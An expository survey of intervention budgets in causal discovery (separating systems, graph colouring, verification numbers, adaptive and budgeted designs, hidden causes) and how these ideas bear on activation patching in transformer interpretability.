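# Experimental design and intervention budgets for learning causal structure, from causal graphs to neural network components

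## Causal graphs, interventions and patching

In statistics and computer science, causal structure learning, or causal discovery, means working out which variables in a system directly influence which others. For example, biologists want to know which genes regulate one another, and economists want to know how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment. Observing a system without disturbing it answers only part of such a question. To answer the rest, a researcher has to intervene by forcing part of the system to take a chosen value, then record what changes. Interventions take money, time or computing power, so researchers have developed theory about how few are needed and how to choose them.

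Researchers also use interventions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. In one standard experiment, they overwrite part of a model during a run and measure how the output changes. A large language model can have billions of parts to overwrite, so these researchers also have a limited intervention budget.

### What observation leaves open

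A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, and the value of Y depends on them and on its own random noise. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) uses a family of mice as an example. A genetic modification raises the weight of a male and an unrelated female, their weights influence their offspring's weight, and the offspring's weight influences the weight of the next generation.

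Such a graph can imply conditional independences that show up in data. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when, once we know the third, learning one tells us nothing more about the other. For example, a mouse's weight helps to predict its grandchild's weight, but not once we know the weight of the parent in between.

Now take three variables, with A linked to B, B linked to C, and no link between A and C. There are four ways to draw the arrows:

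- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C
- A → B ← C

In the last of these graphs, B is a collider, meaning that the arrows from A and C both point to it. A and C are independent but become dependent once we know B. For example, smoke and a test button can each set off an alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there is no smoke, somebody probably pressed the button. In the other three graphs, A and C are dependent but become independent once we know B. Observational data can therefore identify the collider, but the other three graphs imply the same independences, so we can't tell them apart by observation without further assumptions about the form of the influences.

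Those three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs are in the same class exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked to each other. An essential graph represents a whole class, with an arrow where every member has that arrow and a plain line where members differ in direction. For the three graphs above, it is A – B – C. The collider graph is the only member of its class, so it is its own essential graph.

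Learning the essential graph from data requires assumptions. The Markov assumption is that every independence the graph implies holds in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that the graph implies every independence in the data, so causal influences never cancel exactly. Suppose W influences Z through X, with strengths 0.5 and 0.8, and through Y, with strengths 0.8 and −0.5. The routes contribute +0.4 and −0.4, so W looks independent of Z even though it causes Z through both. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) notes that under these two assumptions, the essential graph can be learned from the full population.

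Faithfulness can be a risky assumption with finite samples, even though exact cancellation occurs only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Squires and Uhler point out that a near-cancellation may look the same as an exact one when the sample is small, and that the set of parameter values violating a version of faithfulness strong enough for finite data can be large.

The theory also commonly assumes no hidden common causes, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. If the experimenter with the mice doesn't record which pairs carry the modification, the weights of two unrelated animals will be correlated, but an arrow between them in either direction would be wrong.

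### What an intervention reveals

An intervention sets the values of one or more variables, overriding their usual causes. In the graph, this removes every arrow into those variables and leaves all other arrows in place. An intervention on a single variable is called atomic. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that randomizing a variable gives information about what it influences but hides what influences it.

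To see this on the path, let A, B and C each have mean 0 and variance 1, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, linear influences, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbors and 0.64 between A and C. All three equivalent graphs can produce precisely these numbers. Now set B to 2 and look at the averages of the other two:

| True graph | Mean of A | Mean of C |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0 | 1.6 |
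| A ← B ← C | 1.6 | 0 |
| A ← B → C | 1.6 | 1.6 |

One experiment separates all three. If the researcher had set A instead, B and C would have changed under A → B → C but not under the other two candidates, so seeing no change would have left both of those possible. The choice of target therefore matters even with three variables. More generally, *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) states that a set of permitted experiments can identify the true model only if, for every pair of candidates, the set includes an experiment on which their predictions differ detectably.

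The table relies on a rule used throughout the theory. *An intervention on a set S reveals the direction of every edge with exactly one end in S.* Suppose an edge joins u, inside S, to v, outside it. If the arrow ran from v to u, the intervention deletes it, and u and v become independent. (No other directed path can lead from u to v, because it would have formed a cycle with the original arrow.) If the arrow ran from u to v, it survives, and v still varies with u whatever else is held fixed. The researcher needs to know from the essential graph that the edge exists, because independence could also mean that u and v have no link at all.

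An experiment that intervenes on the variables in S reveals nothing about an edge between two of them, because it overrides the influence in either direction. Eberhardt and colleagues call this a zero-information test for that pair. For a pair with neither variable in S, the experiment is an adjacency test, which shows whether a link exists but does not in general orient it. Squires and Uhler state the rule more precisely: two graphs from one Markov equivalence class remain indistinguishable after a set of interventions exactly when every edge with one end inside an intervention and one end outside it points the same way in both graphs. All the information that an ideal intervention adds to observation is therefore in the directions of these cut edges.

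Knowing the direction of some edges often determines the direction of others. On the undirected path A–B–C, if setting A changes B, then A → B, and the edge between B and C must run from B to C. If it ran the other way, B would be a collider, which observational data would already have revealed. This is one of Christopher Meek's four rules, which *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) sets out in full. Another rule covers triangles. If A → B → C and the edge between A and C is undirected, it must run from A to C, because the reverse would create a cycle. The other two rules combine the same prohibitions, on new colliders and on cycles, in arrangements of four variables. Applying the four rules until nothing changes orients every edge whose direction follows from the arrows already known.

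The number of edges a single experiment orients therefore depends on its result. On a longer path A – B – C – D – E, a result of A → B orients all four edges, but a result of B → A orients only the edge between A and B.

### A transformer as a graph of components

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention heads mostly move information between positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far.

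This structure makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, as *AtP* does (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to another when the first one's output is a direct input to the second. A component here is any part that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, a neuron, a layer, or a connection between parts. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behavior.

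The researcher chooses how finely to divide a network into components, and no choice is obviously right. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span several layers. These components are convenient to intervene on, but each may not have a single function.

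Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that, for a fixed input, a neural network is a causal model with no randomness, and that fixing an activation (the value a component computes during a run) is an intervention in the ordinary sense. Two kinds of intervention are common. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a contrasting input and measures the change in the network's output.

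*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the inserted activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

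To put a number on the shift we need a scalar metric. A common one is the logit difference, the model's raw score for one candidate token minus its score for another. Write M(x) for the model's output on prompt x, L for the metric, and n(x′) for the activation of component n on the contrasting prompt x′. The patching effect, in the form Kramár and colleagues use, is

effect(n; x, x′) = L( M(x | do(n ← n(x′))) ) − L( M(x) )

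where "do" marks the forced replacement, after which the rest of the model computes as usual. (Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs need checking before anyone compares results.) The formula extends to a set of components replaced together.

Suppose L, the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If patching one head raises L on the Colosseum prompt to −1, the effect is −1 − (−4) = 3. Asiaee divides the effect by the gap in L between the two unpatched runs and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here the gap is 9, so the recovery is one third.

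Later components can partly compensate for a disturbed one, so a small effect is weaker evidence than it seems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this tendency, called self-repair, for ablated attention heads. It weakens the inference in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the relevant information is elsewhere.

Each such measurement is an exact patch. A single patch takes three forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output: one on each prompt and one with the replacement. The two unpatched runs can be reused for every component, so each further component adds one pass. Testing N components on P prompt pairs takes P × (N + 2) passes, which is 14,600 for 144 attention heads and 100 pairs. That is practical on a small model, but testing every neuron in a large model is not. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, one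 for each neuron at each position, in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching addresses this by using gradients to estimate the same effects for all components at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The currencies of a budget

Depending on what researchers count, "few experiments" can mean few interventions, variables intervened on, samples or prompts, rounds, or forward and backward passes. A plan that uses few of one can use many of another.

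Most theorems about causal graphs count each experiment as one intervention, however many variables it sets. Choo and colleagues show that this count can diverge from the number or cost of the variables set. In a star graph, where one central variable is linked to many outer ones, setting the center orients every edge in a single experiment. But if the center is very expensive to set, setting all the outer variables one at a time costs less. They note that in a study of smoking, for example, changing people's diet is easier than making them smoke. The distinction nearly disappears inside a neural network, because overwriting fifty attention heads in one forward pass takes about as long as overwriting one.

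The cleanest theorems leave out sample size. Choo and colleagues assume unlimited data from each intervention, whereas *Bayesian sample size determination for causal discovery* (2022) plans the sample size together with the choice of variables to manipulate. In a neural network, the counterpart of sample size is the number of prompts. Patching one prompt pair gives the same number every time, but the average effect over a family of prompts has to be estimated. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the number of tests is fixed in advance, Asiaee's formula gives ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) as the number of tests needed to get within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ. Getting within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests.

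A round is a batch of interventions that the researcher chooses before seeing any of their results. A fixed design has one round because the researcher chooses every intervention in advance, while an adaptive design lets the researcher choose each intervention after seeing earlier results. *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery* (2023) studies intermediate designs, in which the researcher has r rounds and wants to use as few interventions as possible. Adaptive designs can need exponentially fewer interventions than fixed ones, but a laboratory that waits weeks for each result may prefer to run more experiments at once.

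Forward and backward passes have no equivalent in genes or mice. A backward pass provides a shortcut by computing how sensitive the output is to every activation in the model.

A more basic difference is that the theorems count the interventions needed to find the direction of unknown arrows, and in a neural network the arrows are known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network with a distribution of inputs as a causal model whose graph is the network's computation graph. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) concludes that intervening on single neurons reveals links to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduces the architecture, which is already known. Researchers still need to learn the size of the effects, meaning which few components, out of thousands or billions, matter for a given behavior and how they act in combination. That is still a problem of choosing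 informative interventions under a budget. Can results that count interventions on causal graphs help researchers decide which components to test?

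## How many experiments a plan fixed in advance needs

A fixed design has to work whichever member of the Markov equivalence class is the true graph. The researcher starts from the essential graph and lists interventions that will orient every undirected edge. Geneticists, for example, can carry out such a plan all at once by intervening on different genes in different cells.

### Cutting every undecided edge

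An intervention cuts an edge when it sets exactly one of the edge's two variables, and it reveals the direction of every edge it cuts. A plan therefore works if it cuts each undecided edge at least once. The need to cut every undecided edge is less obvious, because Meek's rules can also orient uncut edges. On the path A – B – C, for example, if setting A shows that A → B, the rules give B → C.

A fixed plan can't depend on that result. If the arrow runs from B to A, the edge between B and C stays undecided and the plan has no experiment left to settle it. *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath, 2017) proved that a fixed design identifies every graph in the class if and only if it cuts every undecided edge. Suppose a plan never cuts the edge between u and v. Some graph in the class puts u and v first, so all their other undecided edges point away from them.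 Reversing the arrow between u and v then creates no cycle and no new collider, so the reversed graph is also in the class. The two graphs differ only on the edge that the plan never cuts, so none of its experiments can tell them apart.

A separating system is a collection of sets such that, for any two items, at least one set contains exactly one of them. A graph separating system has to do this only for items that share an edge. The fixed designs that always work are exactly the graph separating systems for the undecided edges, so finding the number of experiments needed is a combinatorics problem.

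### Binary labels

The hardest case is a complete graph, in which every pair of variables is linked. It has no colliders with unlinked parents, so observational data can't reveal the direction of any edge. Eberhardt and colleagues showed that if each experiment may set only one variable, N variables (for N above 2) need N − 1 experiments in the worst case. A plan with fewer experiments leaves at least two variables unset, so it never cuts the edge between them.

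If an experiment may set any number of variables, the number of experiments needed falls to log₂ N, rounded up. The plan gives each variable a different binary label, and experiment i sets the variables whose label has a 1 in position i. Any two labels differ in some position, and the experiment for that position sets only one of the two variables, which cuts the edge between them. No fixed plan can do better, because each variable is either set or not set in each experiment, so m experiments allow only 2^m patterns. If there are more variables than patterns, two variables share a pattern, and no experiment sets one without the other.

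With eight fully connected variables there are 28 edges, and labels of three bits are enough:

| Experiment | Variables set | Edges cut for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 16 |
| 2 | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 8 |
| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 4 |

Seven atomic interventions would also cut all 28 edges, but each cuts fewer new edges than the one before, from 7 for the first down to 1 for the last. An experiment on k of N variables cuts k(N − k) edges of a complete graph, which is largest when k is half of N. But the three large experiments set variables 12 times in total, compared with 7 for the atomic ones.

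Without an essential graph, the researcher also has to learn which variables are linked, which sometimes takes one more experiment. In the table, every experiment sets variable 111, so none can distinguish an arrow into 111 from no link. One round of plain observation can distinguish the two. With seven variables, the researcher can leave out the label 111 and doesn't need the extra round. Eberhardt and colleagues give the worst-case number of experiments as log₂ N rounded down, plus one, which is 3 for seven variables and 4 for eight.

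In a graph that is not complete, two variables with no link between them can share a label. Assigning labels so that linked variables always differ is called graph coloring. If χ is the smallest number of colors that works, the smallest fixed design has log₂ χ experiments, rounded up. The path A – B – C – D – E needs two colors, so one experiment that sets B and D together cuts all four edges.

Coloring is slow for graphs in general, but there are fast methods for chordal graphs, in which any cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut edge across it. The undecided parts of an essential graph are always chordal. In a chordal graph, χ equals the size of the largest clique, a set of variables that are all linked to one another. Eberhardt (2012), in *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery*, had conjectured that the largest clique determines the number of experiments, but could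 not rule out that overlapping cliques might require more. The coloring result confirms the conjecture. Eberhardt's example of a ring of five variables shows why chordality matters. The ring has no clique larger than two, yet no single experiment cuts all five edges. Such a ring can't be an undecided part of an essential graph, because any way of directing it without a cycle creates a collider that observation would have revealed.

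### A limit on the size of each experiment

Setting half of the variables at once is often impractical. In biology, each additional variable may require its own genomic intervention. Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions*, therefore studied designs in which no experiment sets more than k of the n variables, with k below n/2. Their design for a complete graph needs at most about

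(n/k) × log_{n/k}(n)

experiments, with both factors rounded up. It replaces the binary labels with labels in base n/k. For each position and each nonzero digit, one experiment sets the variables that have that digit in that position. Two different labels differ somewhere, at least one of the two digits there is nonzero, and the experiment for that digit cuts the edge. The labeling also has to spread the digits evenly, so that no digit appears in the same position for more than k variables.

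If n = 1,024 and k = 32, then n/k = 32, and two-digit labels are enough because 32² = 1,024. The formula gives 32 × 2 = 64 experiments. We can picture the variables on a 32 × 32 grid, with each experiment setting one row or one column. Setting either of two rows separates the variables in one from those in the other, so the plan can skip one row. It can skip one column for the same reason, which leaves 62 experiments.

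| Most variables per experiment | Experiments | Times the plan sets a variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 62 | 1,984 |
| 512 | 10 | 5,120 |

The grid also corrects an earlier result by showing that 62 experiments plus one round of observation are enough. Eberhardt and colleagues had concluded that (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments, or 111 for these numbers, are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Their argument splits the variables into groups of k and assumes that one experiment can work inside only two groups, but a column of the grid takes one variable from each of 32 groups.

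Shanmugam and colleagues show that any plan made without randomness needs at least (n/k) × log_{en/k}(n) experiments, where e is about 2.718. Here that means at least 50 experiments, so the grid, with 62, is close to the best possible.

A weaker bound of n/(2k), or 16 in this example, holds even for plans that choose targets at random and react to earlier results. If the variables of a complete graph are listed in causal order, reversing the arrow between two neighbors in the list changes no other arrow and creates no cycle, so an experiment has to cut that edge directly. At least one of every two neighbors in the list must therefore be set. This requires setting at least n/2 variables, and each experiment can set at most k, so the plan needs at least n/(2k) experiments.

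Randomization helps because a predictable plan does badly on graphs with certain orders, but no single graph is bad for most random choices. With no limit on the size of an experiment, randomized plans that also use earlier results need on the order of log log n experiments, where a fixed design needs log n. With a limit of k, Shanmugam and colleagues prove that the expected number is on the order of (n/k) log log k. This is not always an improvement on a fixed design. If k is the square root of n, as in the grid, the fixed design needs only two-digit labels however large n becomes, while log log k keeps growing.

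For graphs with few edges, a better guide is the smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of variables that includes at least one end of every edge. A plan must set such a cover to cut every edge, so if the smallest cover has τ variables, the plan needs at least τ/k experiments. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) builds a plan by finding the smallest cover, coloring it, and splitting each color into batches of at most k. On random graphs of 10,000 variables with about three edges per variable and k = 10, the lower bound averaged 506 experiments, and a version of the method that also accounts for costs found designs with 510.

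### Unequal costs

These counts treat all variables as equally easy to set. Kocaoglu and colleagues give each variable its own cost, and define the cost of an experiment as the sum of the costs of the variables it sets. A variable that nobody can set, such as whether a person has cancer, has an infinite cost.

When the number of experiments is unlimited, the lowest-cost design finds the group of variables with the highest total cost that has no links among its members, and never sets any of them. It then colors the remaining variables and sets each color once. Suppose B and D on the path A – B – C – D – E cost 5 each and the others cost 1 each. The design leaves B and D alone and sets A, C and E together, at a total cost of 3. Kocaoglu and colleagues proved that this method is optimal and runs in polynomial time on chordal graphs.

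The problem changes when the number of experiments is also limited. A variable's cost then counts once for every 1 in its label, so the plan should give expensive variables labels with few 1s, and there are only so many of those. For eight fully connected variables that cost 1 each, the cheapest designs are:

| Experiments allowed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

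A complete graph is an easy case, because no two variables can share a label. In other graphs, the experimenter also has to choose which unlinked variables should share one. Lindgren and colleagues proved that finding the design with the lowest total cost is then NP-hard, even if all variables cost the same, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Finding the design with the fewest experiments is still easy on chordal graphs.

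Lindgren and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. It finds the set of unlinked variables with the highest total cost, gives that set the lowest-cost unused label, removes it from the graph, and repeats. They prove that, if the costs are first rounded, the total cost is at most slightly more than twice the minimum, provided the plan may use at least log₂ χ + log₂ log₂ n + 5 experiments. A design strictly needs only log₂ χ. In their tests, the method was allowed only five experiments, too few for the guarantee to apply, but its total cost still came close to the minimum. On 10,000 variables it took 5 seconds, while an exact solver took 128.

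They also found that, with k limited to 10, going from 510 experiments to 561 lowered the total cost by 22%. A laboratory whose variables are expensive to intervene on might well accept 10% more experiments for that saving.

### A budget too small to finish

Sometimes the budget allows too few experiments for a separating system. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2017), in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, ask which k atomic interventions, all chosen in advance, orient the most edges on average. They treat every graph in the Markov equivalence class as equally likely, and they count both the edges that the interventions cut and those that Meek's rules then orient.

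On the path A – B – C – D – E, the class has five members, one for each variable that could be the source of all the arrows. Setting C orients all four edges if C is the source and three otherwise, an average of 3.2. Setting B or D orients 2.8 edges on average, and setting A or E orients 1.6.

A greedy method picks the best single target, then the target that adds most to it, and so on. With a budget of two, it picks C first, and any second target then raises the average to 3.6 oriented edges. The best pair, B and D, always orients all four edges, so the greedy choice achieves 90% of the best result.

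Ghassami and colleagues proved that greedy selection of targets always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The proof depends on a fact about Meek's rules: two sets of interventions together orient exactly the edges that at least one of them orients alone. A new target therefore adds only the edges that earlier targets missed, so it never adds more to a large set of targets than to a smaller set inside it. This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity.

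To prove the guarantee, let the gap be the difference between the best possible average with k targets and the current one. Adding all k of the best targets would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them alone closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks a target that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap, which is less than 1/e of it.

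Computing the average exactly means going through every member of the class, which can be enormous, so Ghassami and colleagues estimate it from a random sample. Sampling weakens the guarantee, but less so as the sample grows. In simulations on 100 random graphs with 20 variables, three interventions oriented more than 90% of the edges that observation had left undecided. On graphs with 10 variables and a budget of two interventions, the greedy method oriented 90% of these edges, compared with 91.6% for the best possible choice. Choosing the variables with the most undecided edges did worse than choosing at random.

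They also tried five gene networks of 100 genes each, from a public benchmark based on known interactions in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. Five interventions oriented at least 65% of the undecided edges in every network. That is a good result for intervening on 5% of the genes, but the method was given the correct essential graph. A biologist would have to estimate that graph from data, and any errors would affect the choice of targets.

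### Hidden causes and feedback loops

The designs so far assume that there are no hidden common causes or causal cycles. Dropping either assumption requires more experiments, because the design can no longer start from an essential graph. Observational data may not even show which variables are directly linked.

Suppose A → B → C, and each pair of variables also has a hidden common cause. To find out whether A also influences C directly, the researcher has to set both A and B in the same experiment and see whether C still varies with A. If only A is set, C would respond through B anyway. Comparing only cases with the same value of B doesn't solve this, because B is a collider between A and the hidden cause of B and C, so the comparison creates a new dependence between A and C. If only B is set, the hidden cause of A and C can still make them vary together.

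Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments are always enough when there are hidden causes. This example disproves the conjecture for researchers who rely on independence tests, as Eberhardt and colleagues did in their analysis.

Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, study graphs with both hidden causes and feedback loops. They sort the variables into groups in which every variable influences every other, directly or indirectly, and arrange the groups in layers from causes to effects. They show that, in the worst case, finding a variable's direct causes requires an experiment that sets all those causes at once while leaving the variable alone. No single experiment can do this for two variables in the same group, because each would have to be both set and left alone.

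For example, take twelve variables in three layers, with one group of four in each:

| What the graph may contain | Experiments needed in the worst case | Size of the largest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loops nor hidden causes | 4 | 6 |
| Loops only | at least 4 | at least 3 |
| Loops and hidden causes | at least 12 | at least 11 |

The top row is for twelve fully connected variables with binary labels and assumes that the essential graph is known. With loops but no hidden causes, the lower bounds depend only on the largest group. With both, the groups add up across layers, and the number of experiments can grow in proportion to the number of variables, which eliminates the logarithmic savings from binary labels.

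Xu and Zhang's own design has four stages:

1. Find which variables influence which, directly or indirectly. Since influence may run both ways, the plan has to test each direction separately. For every two variables of different colors, one experiment sets the first and not the second, and another does the reverse. This takes at most twice log₂ χ experiments, with the logarithm rounded up.
2. Sort the variables into groups and layers, then set each variable's possible causes together to find the direct arrows.
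3. For each pair with no arrow between them, set all the direct causes of both. If the two variables are still dependent, they share a hidden cause.
4. For each pair with an arrow in one direction, compare what happens to the effect when the cause merely has a certain value and when the experimenter sets it to that value. A difference reveals a hidden cause.

The method recovers every arrow and every hidden cause, except a hidden cause shared by two variables joined by an arrow. The number and size of its experiments match the worst-case lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for recovering the arrows and for recovering the hidden causes of pairs not joined by an arrow.

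## How much is saved by choosing each experiment from earlier results

A fixed plan has to cut every undecided edge, but an adaptive plan can skip edges that Meek's rules have already oriented. Depending on the shape of the graph, this can save nearly all of the interventions or none of them. This comparison again assumes that there are no hidden causes or feedback loops and that the researcher knows the essential graph.

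### A path of fifteen variables

Suppose the essential graph is a path of 15 variables, X1 to X15, with all 14 edges undirected. Learning the graph means finding the source, the one variable from which every arrow points away.

A fixed plan of atomic interventions needs seven experiments, because each one cuts at most two of the 14 edges. Setting X2, X4 and so on up to X14 is enough.

An adaptive plan first intervenes on X8, the middle variable. If X7 and X9 both respond, X8 is the source. If only X9 responds, the source is somewhere from X1 to X7, and Meek's rules orient everything to the right of X7. The researcher then sets X4, which leaves at most three candidates, and then the middle one of those, which leaves at most one, so three interventions always suffice. Each further intervention roughly doubles the length of path that the researcher can orient. For 1,023 variables, an adaptive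 plan needs at most 9 interventions and a fixed plan needs 511.

Confirming a correct guess takes only one experiment. If a colleague says that X6 is the source, the researcher sets X6 and checks that X5 and X7 both change. Meek's rules then orient the remaining edges.

These counts are for atomic interventions, which set one variable at a time. If an experiment may set seven variables at once, a fixed plan needs only one experiment, and an adaptive plan can't use fewer.

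### What it takes to confirm a guess

The verification number of a causal graph, written ν, is the fewest interventions needed to confirm a correct guess of the graph. No search can use fewer, because finding the true graph also confirms it. Any interventions a search uses beyond ν result from not knowing the graph in advance.

The verification number depends on the graph's covered edges. An edge u → v is covered if u and v have the same parents, not counting u itself. If X6 is the source of the path, the edges from X6 to X5 and from X6 to X7 are covered. The edge from X7 to X8 is not, because X6 is a parent of X7 but not of X8.

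Choo and colleagues proved that a set of interventions confirms a causal graph exactly when it cuts every covered edge whose direction cannot be determined from observational data. If each intervention targets a single variable, the smallest confirming set is therefore a minimum vertex cover of those edges.

As in a fixed plan, every such edge needs cutting because reversing it alone gives another graph in the class. Reversing a covered edge u → v creates no new collider, because the two variables share all their other parents. It also creates no cycle. A cycle would require a second route from u to v, and the last variable before v on that route would also be a parent of u, which is impossible because u influences it.

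Cutting the covered edges is also enough, because Meek's rules then orient all the others. Go through the variables in causal order, and suppose that every edge among the variables before v already has a direction. If some edges into v are still undecided, take the one from the latest parent, u. This edge can't be covered, so one of two things must be true:

- u has a parent w that is not a parent of v. Then w and v have no link, and the edge must run from u to v, because the reverse would make u a collider.
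- v has another parent w that is not a parent of u. If u and w have no link, v is a collider and observation has already oriented the edge. If they do have a link, it runs from u to w. Since w comes later than u, the arrow from w to v is already known, and u → v follows because the reverse would create a cycle.

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard for graphs in general, but it is quick here because the covered edges form separate trees. Suppose u → v and w → v were both covered. Then w would have to be a parent of u, and u a parent of w. The causal graph has no cycles, so each variable has at most one incoming covered edge, which rules out loops among the covered edges. To find a minimum cover, the researcher takes an outermost edge of a tree and picks its inner end, which touches every covered edge the tip does and perhaps more. The researcher then removes the edges that variable touches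 and repeats until none remain.

Trees also make it easy to combine interventions, because two colors are enough to color a tree so that neighbors always differ. The researcher can set variables of the same color together and still cut every covered edge. Choo and colleagues showed that if each experiment may set up to k variables, confirmation takes at least ν/k experiments, rounded up, and at most one more than that.

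In a complete graph, the covered edges are the ones that join neighbors in the causal order. With 15 variables they form a chain of 14 edges, so even confirming a correct guess takes seven interventions. Searching adaptively can take 14, because each variable the researcher sets may turn out to come first among those not yet set, and that result does not reveal the order of the rest.

| 15 variables, atomic interventions | Fixed plan | Adaptive plan, worst case | Confirming a correct guess |
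|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Complete graph | 14 | 14 | 7 |

### Searching by halves

Choo and colleagues extended the search on the path to every essential graph:

1. Separate the undecided edges into connected parts. Arrows in one part reveal nothing about another.
2. In each part, find a clique whose removal leaves only pieces with at most half of that part's variables.
3. Set each member of the clique in an experiment of its own.
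4. Apply Meek's rules. If any edges are still undecided, return to step 1.

On a path, the clique in step 2 is a single variable near the middle, so the method is binary search. In general, the method relies on a 1984 theorem by Gilbert, Rose and Edenbrandt that every chordal graph has a clique that splits it this way and is smaller than the graph's largest clique. An algorithm can find such a clique in time proportional to the number of edges.

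The total number of interventions is the number of passes through these steps multiplied by the number of interventions in each pass. Each pass at least halves the largest undecided part, so n variables need at most log₂ n passes.

Suppose the largest clique in a part has ω vertices. Even confirming the edge directions in that part takes at least ⌊ω/2⌋ interventions. The clique that splits the part has at most ω − 1 vertices, which is at most 2⌊ω/2⌋. Any set of interventions that confirms the whole graph must confirm each part using only the interventions inside that part, so these minimums add up across the parts. A pass therefore uses at most 2ν interventions, where ν is the smallest number that can confirm the whole graph, and the whole search uses at most 2ν log₂ n.

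No algorithm can guarantee using fewer than order log n times ν interventions on every graph, since a path has ν = 1 and needs about log₂ n. Many graphs need fewer relative to ν. On a complete graph, intervening on all but one of the variables, one at a time, is always enough, and this takes at most about 2ν interventions.

If each experiment may set up to k variables, the method is guaranteed to use at most on the order of log n × log k times as many experiments as are needed to confirm the graph with experiments of that size. The extra log k factor comes from the separating systems the method uses to orient the edges inside the cliques.

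Choo and colleagues compared their search with earlier methods on 100 random graphs per setting. Their search used about as many interventions as the best earlier method and ran roughly ten times faster on treelike graphs of up to 500 variables. Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, instead solved an integer program before each experiment. In their simulations, this approach recovered the full graph with fewer interventions than random choice, which is a weak baseline because it often picks a variable whose edges will reveal little.

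### Lower bounds for a whole class

A researcher planning a budget can't calculate ν, because it depends on the unknown true graph. They can instead use a universal lower bound, which depends only on the essential graph. No set of atomic interventions smaller than this bound can orient any member of the class.

The bound of ω/2 for each undecided part, rounded down, comes from *Active Structure Learning of Causal DAGs via Directed Clique Tree* (2020). It takes account of only one clique in each part, so it can be far too low. Porwal, Srivastava and Sinha (2021), in *Universal Lower Bound for Causal Structure Learning with Interventions*, improved it to

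(n − r)/2, rounded up,

where n is the number of variables in a part and r is its number of maximal cliques, meaning cliques that no further variable can join.

The proof arranges the variables in a causal order that divides into r blocks. Each block is a clique, and the edge between any two consecutive variables in a block is covered. A block of m variables therefore contains a chain of m − 1 covered edges, and the researcher has to set at least (m − 1)/2 of its variables. Adding these minimums across the blocks gives the bound.

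Porwal and colleagues also proved that n − r interventions are always enough to confirm the true graph. These interventions cover every variable except those that come last, in causal order, in a maximal clique. The lower bound is therefore at least about half the number of interventions needed.

For example, a graph made of ten five-variable cliques that all share one central variable has 41 variables and 10 maximal cliques. The older lower bound on the number of interventions needed is 2, and the newer one is 16. Whichever graph in the class is true, 31 interventions are enough to confirm it.

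Both bounds can still be too low. Choo and colleagues give the example of a windmill with three triangles that share a center, plus a stand, which is one more variable linked only to the center. The graph has 8 variables and 4 maximal cliques, and its largest cliques have three variables, so the older bound is 1 and the newer one is 2, but the true minimum is 3.

If the stand is the source, the covered edges are the one from the stand to the center and the outer edge of each triangle. No two of these four edges share a variable, so confirmation takes four interventions. It also takes four if the center is the source. If the source is an outer variable of one triangle, the edge between the center and the stand is not covered. The source's triangle has two covered edges that share a variable, and each of the other two triangles has one covered edge, so three interventions are enough.

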